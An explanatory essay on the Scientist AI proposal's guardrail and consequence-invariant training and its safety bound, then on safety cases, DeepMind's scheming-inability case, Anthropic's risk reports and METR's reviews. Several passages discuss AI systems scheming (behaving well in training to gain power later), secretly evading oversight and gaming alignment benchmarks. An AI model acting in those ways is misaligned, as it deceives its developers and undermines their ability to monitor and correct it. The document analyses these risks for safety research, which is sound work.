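Human writing contains flattery, lies and plans, and a model that learns to imitate it may also learn the goals behind it. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by rewriting its source text before training, a step called contextualisation. Measurements, program outputs and proved theorems become plain factual statements. Everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a record that the claim appeared in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ in 2025. The claim's truth is a separate, unobserved variable, and the system has to estimate its probability from the rest of the data.

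The paper gives requirements for this step but no finished algorithm. An algorithm that labelled a false claim as a fact would add it to the training data as truth. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and suggest handling them with data-quality checks and extra caution.

A network called the Predictor, written Q, then learns to give the probability Q(y | x) that statement y is true in context x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior Pₙ, which is obtained by updating a prior over possible causal descriptions of the world on the n records in the dataset. The prior could, for example, favour short descriptions. In singular learning theory the posterior is over a network's weights, whereas here it is over states of the world. The training objective J has to be zero when Q equals Pₙ and positive otherwise.

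The last part is a guardrail that uses the Predictor to check the Predictor's own answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates the probability at 55%. Before releasing that figure, the system uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm H if the user sees the answer and if the user gets no answer. It withholds the answer if showing it raises the estimated log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α. If the probability of H is 30% with the answer and 1% without it, the increase is about 3.7.

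### Training that ignores consequences

Suppose a Brazilian footballer gets a prize for correctly predicting the result of a match. LawZero points out that the player could win it by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A predictor could have a similar incentive if its training depended on what happened after people used its answers.

Consequence-invariant training removes this incentive. It forbids any part of training, including the choice between saved versions of the model, from rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers. Training uses a fixed dataset, and deployment outcomes can enter only as ordinary records in a later training run. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, as the guardrail requires. RLHF breaks the rule, and so does the common practice of keeping whichever version did better with users.

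The formal definition uses symmetry. Let σ be any reshuffling of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin flips. Let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q answers the reshuffled question. The objective is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q) for every such σ. The training process is consequence-invariant if a step from σQ to σQ′ is always as probable as the step from Q to Q′. A process that favoured predictors for making heads more likely would fail this test, because it would treat Q and σQ differently when σ swaps heads and tails.

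Bengio and colleagues prove that Pₙ itself has this symmetry. In their example of its limits, a number moves up or down at random, and the released forecasts influence its direction. A predictor with the symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because its mirror image would steer towards −5. But it can steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on each harmful outcome having equally probable alternatives that σ can exchange it for. It isn't obvious that an event such as humans losing control of an AI system has such alternatives, and the paper leaves this open.

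### The result in the limit

Designers choose a harm H and a limit A on how much a whole deployment may raise the log-odds of H. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise those log-odds by more than A, compared with never answering anything. The probabilities in this definition come from the ideal posterior Pₙ, so the definition depends on the harm forecast under Pₙ, which may differ from the harm that actually occurs.

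The simpler of the two safety results is asymptotic. As computation grows, Q approaches Pₙ, so the guarded system approaches an ideal system that uses Pₙ. If the ideal system raises the log-odds of H by at most A, then in the limit the guarded system does too.

This result assumes that training converges to Pₙ, which the paper doesn't prove for any network. Even under this assumption, the trained predictor can be wrong on a shrinking share of queries, and those might be the ones that matter. The result must also assume that the ideal system is safe over a whole deployment, because many acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. For example, suppose α is 0.1 and the system releases 100 answers that each add 0.09 to the log-odds of H. If these effects add up, a risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes 45%.

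### The bound at every stage

Real training stops long before the limit, and the main result, Theorem 5.26, covers every step on the way. It divides predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same value of J. Two numbers then determine the bound:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band when the network's weights are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any step.

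At every training step, the theorem gives

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof takes a few lines. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most C_bad times its initial value, which is at most R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it obeys the same limit. Here is an invented example with three bands:

| Loss band | Dangerous at the start, per million | Dangerous after training, per million | Increase |
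|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 | 1× |
| Medium | 4 | 20 | 5× |
| Low | 2 | 40 | 20× |

R_shell is 4 in a million and C_bad is 20, so the bound is 80 in a million. The true probability can't exceed 40 in a million. The bound is looser because it combines the worst share from one band with the worst increase from another.

The theorem's extra condition on training, Requirement 5.23, is that C_bad is finite, which is a very weak condition. If every predictor in the low band were dangerous after training, the share would have grown 500,000-fold, which is still finite, and the bound on the probability would be 2. A finite C_bad always exists if there are finitely many bands and, as the paper also assumes, training never reaches predictors that had no chance of appearing at the start. The bound is therefore informative only if the product is small, and the theorem gives no way to calculate the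 product. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once the requirement is granted, and they support the size of the two numbers with informal arguments.

### Why coordinated errors might be rare

The argument for a small R_shell applies to harms that require many errors. In the paper's example, a predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to many initially healthy users. The chatbot would have to influence each user gradually, and the guardrail would have to misjudge the risk each time. If there are 100 critical moments for each of 100 users, and the guardrail has an independent 1% chance of error at each moment, the chance that it makes all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

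As with the repeated debates in the safety case sketch, shared errors would defeat this calculation. Suppose that one predictor in 1,000 has a blind spot that makes it miss every critical query, while all the others miss each one independently with probability 1%:

| Critical queries | Share that miss all, independent errors only | Share that miss all, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
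| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

One such blind spot seems quite likely during training. The guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of not answering. A predictor that has learned chemistry, but not yet how its own answers affect people, would estimate the same risk for both, so the guardrail would withhold nothing. This single gap in knowledge would produce all the errors together, without any hidden goal. The paper argues that starting with all log-odds near zero helps, because a missed harm requires a low estimated probability. But the guardrail's rule uses the difference between two estimates, which is also near zero at the start. An untrained predictor's answers are too poor to do much harm, so the risky period would come later, once the answers are useful. The paper requires training to include enough queries about harm, which should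 help to close the gap, but the theorem doesn't show when it would close.

An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. In its simplest case, a predictor's deviation from Pₙ is an arrow pointing in a random direction in a space with many dimensions, roughly one for each query. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, 100 of them matter for the harm, and a predictor is dangerous if at least 5% of the arrow's squared length lies in those 100. On average, 1% of the squared length lies there, and the paper's formula gives an upper limit of about 2 in 10⁹⁰ on the fraction of predictors that are dangerous. But a network uses the same weights for all its answers, so its errors on related questions tend to be correlated. If the 10,000 queries behaved like only 100 independent dimensions, one of which mattered, the same formula would give a limit of 13%. Bengio and colleagues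 acknowledge that the argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that many low-loss predictors share.

### Whether rarity survives training

Being rare among untrained networks would not by itself make a dangerous predictor unlikely to emerge from training, because useful networks are even rarer. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that random initialisation would produce a network that behaves almost identically to a trained version of Pythia with 31 million parameters. The estimate is one in 10 to the power of 360 million, far smaller than the chatbot example's 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Training finds such networks by reducing the loss, which is why the theorem compares only predictors with similar loss.

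Training could still make dangerous predictors more likely within a band if they shared a feature that affects the optimiser, such as steep gradients or low curvature. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would have to be accidental, since nothing in training rewards harm. They expect the logarithm of the increase in probability to be at most on the order of the number of coordinated errors. In the geometric example with 10,000 dimensions, even an increase by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, would leave a bound of around 1 in 10⁴⁶. With only 100 effective dimensions, any increase above eightfold would make the bound vacuous. The number of effectively independent errors therefore matters more to the argument than the exact value of C_bad.

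Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied a similar question but measured accuracy on new images rather than danger. They compared networks trained by gradient descent with networks drawn at random from all those that classified every training image correctly. Gradient descent's advantage in accuracy generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 images to 600. This mildly supports the idea that training behaves like a random draw among networks with equal loss. But the networks had at most about 152,000 weights, each restricted to two values, and typical accuracy is little evidence of how rare networks behave.

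### The opposite counting argument

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that predictors with goals of their own fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines a counting argument that points toward the opposite conclusion. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Many different long-term goals would give a model a reason to do this, while relatively few goals match what the designers wanted. If training is about equally likely to produce any model that behaves well, it may well produce a schemer. Carlsmith gave this argument some weight but did not treat it as conclusive.

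The two arguments don't directly contradict each other. Carlsmith counts the goals a goal-directed model might have, while Bengio and colleagues count patterns of error among predictors. Most goal-directed models could be schemers even if hardly any predictors were goal-directed. The training also differs, because Carlsmith was concerned with models that learn to pursue outcomes, and consequence-invariant training is designed to prevent that.

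Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope responded to the scheming argument in 2024 by arguing that similar counting would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks usually do well on new data. We can learn little about what training will produce from counting possible functions or goals unless we know how much of the weight space each one occupies and which regions training tends to reach.

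This reply also weakens the case for a small R_shell. Suppose a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs classifies 1,000 new pictures correctly. Training never rewarded any of those answers, and if they were independent coin flips, the chance of getting them all right would be about 1 in 10³⁰¹. The network gets them right because it learned something general. A tendency to underestimate risk could spread across thousands of queries in the same way. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that generalise badly occupy smaller regions of weight space, which suggests that simple patterns are favoured. A complicated secret plan is probably not simple in this sense, but a uniform bias towards "safe" might be.

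### What the theorems leave out

Bengio and colleagues exclude several sources of harm:

- honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation
- people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor
- hazards that the posterior itself fails to recognise
- a prior or dataset that someone has manipulated, and queries designed to defeat the system
- agents built on top of the predictor, and several predictors that interact.

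The theorem's definition of "dangerous" excludes unrecognised hazards. If nothing in the data suggests that a compound is poisonous, Pₙ assigns it a low risk, and a predictor that releases the recipe counts as safe even if the compound would kill many people. More training can't fix this, because Pₙ depends only on the prior and the dataset.

The exclusion of agents matters for LawZero's own plans. Be Giant reports that Scientist AI will first be used to monitor other AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that are too risky. The theorem could support a claim that the predictor inside such a product has no dangerous pattern of errors, but the safety of the whole product would need a separate argument. In particular, stopping an agent halfway through a task may not be a safe default, even though refusing to answer usually is.

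### Objections and replies

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the work as a formal safety case. It addresses some of the objections critics had raised to the 2025 proposal.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that an honest answer can be dangerous. Asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe steps that include building an AI agent. The guardrail is meant to catch such answers, but it can only do so if Pₙ recognises the danger. The post also argues that a system can't learn causes without acting, because correlations alone don't determine them. This objection is weaker if the system learns from records of experiments as well as ordinary text, because it could then learn from other people's interventions. Bengio and colleagues want the data to include medical studies and replicated measurements, but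 they still have to assume that the data are informative enough.

A comment on the forum's page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that errors in a predictor's model of the world could work like persistent goals, even if the predictor has no hidden aim. The definition of a dangerous predictor already covers this case, because it depends only on the effects of the predictor's answers. The theorem therefore applies whatever causes the errors, although a shared cause makes them less independent.

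Bengio and colleagues respond in much the same way to the worry that the network might contain an inner optimiser, a learned process with its own objective. To do harm, such a process would have to cause a coordinated pattern of errors, and they argue that these patterns are rare at any given loss. They also require the system to reason through explicit statements in ordinary language. A second network, the Explainer, proposes these statements, and the Predictor evaluates them. A false justification should then conflict with other probabilities and increase the loss. They concede that this requirement doesn't reveal knowledge the network can't put into words.

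### Checking the conditions on a real network

Nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad for a large network, as the paper acknowledges. Even deciding whether a given predictor is dangerous requires Pₙ, which is intractable, so a tester would have to use a substitute such as experts' judgements of risk. With a perfect substitute, the tester could bound the chance of training a dangerous predictor directly, without the theorem. Showing with 95% confidence that this chance is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 complete training runs, none of which produced a dangerous predictor.

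The paper proposes looking for counterexamples instead. Researchers would train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar loss. If they found many, R_shell could not be small, but finding none would prove little. They could also test whether gradients or curvature indicate which predictors in a band make harmful errors. If so, training might be able to concentrate on those predictors.

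The closest experiment so far tests whether current language models have the consistency that Scientist AI's objective would enforce. Suppose a model thinks that a source is careful with probability 0.7, and that the source's claim is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if not. The model should give the claim a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for such probabilities in separate conversations. Direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the probabilities calculated from their other answers by less than 2 percentage points on average. Four of the seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol to a small degree, had inconsistencies that persisted when the questions were reworded. In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, though this is partly automatic, since two answers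 that disagree can't both be right.

Developers could therefore use consistency to flag unreliable answers even when nobody knows the truth. But a predictor that underestimated every risk would pass if its answers were consistent with each other. A more direct test would adapt the method of Pakman and colleagues to small networks that answer questions about risk. It would count how often errors on different questions occur together among networks with equal loss. If they occurred together much more often than independent errors would, the calculation behind figures like 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would fail even for these small networks.

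## How a proof is used and reviewed in a safety case

A theorem such as the Scientist AI bound can't show by itself that a system is safe, because someone also has to show that its conditions hold for that system. Safety engineers have a standard way to lay out such reasoning, called claims–arguments–evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define the three parts:

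- A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "this model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack".
- Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as test results.
- An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim.

A theorem about training belongs in the argument. It has the form "if A, B and C hold, then D holds", so it justifies the step from A, B and C to D. The proof is evidence that this step is valid. Lee and colleagues list formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, alongside tests, expert judgement and data from actual use. But the proof doesn't support A, B or C, so each is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. If a developer simply attached the proof to the claim "D holds", a reader could easily miss that nobody had checked A, B and C.

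### A worked example

Differential privacy only limits how much a model can improve an attacker's chances, so no theorem lets a developer who trains a model with DP-SGD claim that nobody can recover its private training data. Suppose one training record contains a random eight-digit code. An attacker without the model guesses it with probability 1 in 100 million. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, an attacker with the model succeeds with probability at most e² times as high, or about 7.4 in 100 million. The developer can claim this bound only for a secret that appears in a single record, because the guarantee weakens rapidly with each copy.

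The narrower claim needs support of several kinds:

| Part | What has to be true | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The algorithm, as specified, has an ε of at most 2 | A proof that independent experts have checked, and the privacy accountant's calculation |
| Assumptions | Batches are random samples, each secret is in one record, and no later step uses the records again | Sampling logs, a search for duplicates, a list of all later training |
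| Implementation | The code clips gradients and adds noise as specified | Tests of the code on neighbouring datasets |
| Audit | Attackers don't detect planted records more often than ε allows | Attacks on many trained models |

The guarantee holds only if the first three parts hold. The audit can expose a mistake in one of those parts, but it isn't a step in the deduction.

Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident in the theorem, 80% in the assumptions and 95% in the implementation. The reviewer's confidence that all three hold can't be above 80%, the lowest of the three. Checking the proof again would therefore achieve little until someone has searched the data for duplicates. If the parts fail independently, the combined confidence is the product of the three figures, about 75%. Otherwise, it could be anywhere from 74%, if no two parts ever fail together, to 80%, if the assumptions fail whenever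 anything else does.

That range is narrow because there are only three parts. With ten parts at 95% each, multiplying them gives 60%, and the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

Independence matters more when one part is a backup for another. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the code has a serious bug, and audits miss one serious bug in five. Multiplying gives a 1% chance of an undetected serious bug. But if the auditors use the same software library as the developers and share their misunderstanding of it, they may miss exactly the bugs the developers missed, which would leave the chance close to 5%.

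All these percentages are far larger than 7.4 in 100 million, so the reviewer's main concern should be whether the guarantee applies. If it doesn't, the code may still be hard to recover, but the audit is the developer's only evidence of that.

### Checking that a theory fits its context

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed a method called Assurance 2.0, propose that engineers reuse arguments of this kind as "theories". A theory is a self-contained description of a technique and the argument for why it works. In principle, a developer could build much of a safety case by taking theories from a library and filling in the parameters. Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026) write in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the reviewer of such a case has to check that the theory is valid in the context where the developer applies it, and that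 the developer has met the criteria for using it.

A theory of DP-SGD might cover only a single release of a model. Suppose that a developer retrains on the same records every month, publishes each version, and reports ε = 2 each time. Each calculation is correct, but an attacker can compare the versions. By the simplest rule, the privacy losses add up, so the total ε after a year is 24. A tighter calculation would give a lower total, but still well above 2. A reviewer who checked only the proof and the code would miss the accumulated privacy loss.

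### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried out this kind of review on a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which here means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The case has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.
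2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, according to DeepMind's tests.

The conclusion must be true if the premises are, so the reviewers concentrated on checking the premises. Six people, including Bloomfield, each spent about a day a week on this for three months.

DeepMind hadn't cited any external theories, so the reviewers skipped the context check. They found theories DeepMind had relied on implicitly and labelled the first premise "Theory 1". They then looked for counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both incidents, one bad change got past ordinary controls without any stealth.

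The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion for financial losses, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that its premise concerns deliberate sabotage. But if an honest mistake can get past the controls, sabotage disguised as a mistake probably can too. This disagreement is harder to settle than the one about Adam's convergence, which Reddi and colleagues settled with a counterexample, because people can still dispute whether CrowdStrike's controls resemble Google's.

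The reviewers also read the literature behind Theory 1. DeepMind had cited two publications as evidence of expert consensus that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers thought these supported only a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. For the claim that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, they found little support beyond a short comparison between AI systems and employees.

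They judged DeepMind's tests to be moderate evidence that the model lacked the abilities on those tasks, and weak evidence that it lacked them in deployment. They didn't put numbers on this, partly because the tests overlapped. Suppose a good result on one test is four times as likely if the model is harmless as if it is dangerous. Starting from even odds, a good result raises the probability that the model is harmless to 80%. A second, independent result of the same strength raises it to 94%, but if the second test only repeats the first, the probability stays at 80%.

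Some of their objections are more about how the system is described than about the argument. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended.

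### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier AI safety cases mostly justify a release after the fact. The developer tests a finished model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe to deploy. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but they argue for safety mainly from the decisions they made throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues want an AI safety case to start before training and continue until the developer retires the system.

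They also object to how some cases are written. In one published template, the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" has evidence attached but no argument, so the reader has to guess why test results would support such an absolute claim.

Theorems about training could help answer the first criticism. A developer decides to use differential privacy before training starts, so the safety case can present it as a design decision with a known effect. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can cope with general-purpose neural networks, but their doubt applies to proofs about the finished network, which differential privacy doesn't require. A theorem about one stage can also tempt a developer to write a separate safety case for that stage, such as a "pretraining safety case". Feakins and colleagues warn against this because the stages affect each other.

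Their proposal is less developed than their criticism. They illustrate the proposal with an argument about deceptive models and weapons, but the evidence comes from published research, not from an assessment of a real system.

### What developers' safety arguments rest on

Anthropic has published several safety arguments about its models, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed them. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, citing experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. In March 2026, METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude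 Opus 4.6, partly because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, but it found several of Anthropic's subclaims weak.

METR hasn't always accepted Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

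Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) organises its case about misalignment into eight claims about the models' capabilities, their observed behaviour, monitoring and the completeness of the list of threats. None of them is a theorem about training. Claim 3.3 comes closest to a theory of training, stating that the training processes used were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden, pervasive misalignment.

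According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic breaks the risk from each kind of misalignment into three factors. Roughly, these are how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it could cause, and how likely Anthropic is to fail to prevent that harm. Many of the estimates depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to evade oversight secretly. If that claim is false, the absence of observed misbehaviour is much weaker evidence.

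An invented example shows how such a shared assumption can make a product of probabilities too low. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a hidden fault and a failure to catch it, and each has a probability of 1% if Claim 1 is true and 50% if it is false. If there is a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false, each probability averages about 3.5%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.12%. The correct probability is 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 25%, or about 1.3%. This is more than ten times as high, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false.

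Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the August report as a best guess that the risk was low. Their reason was also mainly that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less that safeguards or alignment training would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

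OpenAI's argument relies more on containment. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company is still working towards full safety cases for its training runs. In September, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its guidelines for the documentation cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. Requiring this documentation would partly meet Feakins and colleagues' demand that safety arguments begin before deployment.

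The main arguments these companies have published about catastrophic risk rely on tests, limited capabilities, monitoring and containment, not on theorems about training. The debate sketch relies on such theorems, but no developer has yet used it to justify a deployment. VaultGemma has a proved guarantee, but it covers only privacy.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. She adds that models may do well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught them to game the tests. A theorem with stated assumptions would at least give outsiders something definite to check. It might also hold for longer than an argument that a model is too limited to cause serious harm, which gets weaker as models become more capable.

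### Whether powerful systems need a quantitative guarantee

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, argued that tests can't provide enough assurance for very powerful systems, and that developers should aim for quantitative guarantees. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

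Suppose an AI system controls the valves in a chemical plant. The world model predicts the pressure that results from each sequence of valve settings. The specification requires the chance of exceeding a safe pressure to stay below one in a million per year. The verifier has to prove that the controller meets this limit. Such a proof would hold however the developer had trained the controller, so it wouldn't need a theorem about training. But if the world model left out corrosion, the plant could explode even though the proof was valid.

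Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that this problem is insurmountable for the threats people worry about most. Proving a new molecule harmless would require an accurate model of the human body, and proving advice harmless would require a model of how people respond to it. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Writing the specification is just as difficult. Nobody has managed to write down everything that people want an assistant to avoid, which is why developers turned to RLHF.

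Dalrymple and colleagues accept that every guarantee is relative to a world model, and want the model to represent its own uncertainty. This helps with known gaps, such as an uncertain rate of corrosion, but not with dangers nobody thought to include. AI systems can now write long computer-checked proofs, as they did for the refutation of SETH, so verification is becoming less of an obstacle, but this doesn't make the specification or the world model more accurate.

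Dickson's reply is convincing for general-purpose chatbots but less so for a valve controller, because engineers understand the physics involved well. It also leaves open what developers should do if he is right. Someone could agree that a guarantee is unattainable for a powerful general system and conclude that nobody should deploy such a system. A developer who rejects that conclusion would have to argue that weaker evidence is enough, given the harm at stake.
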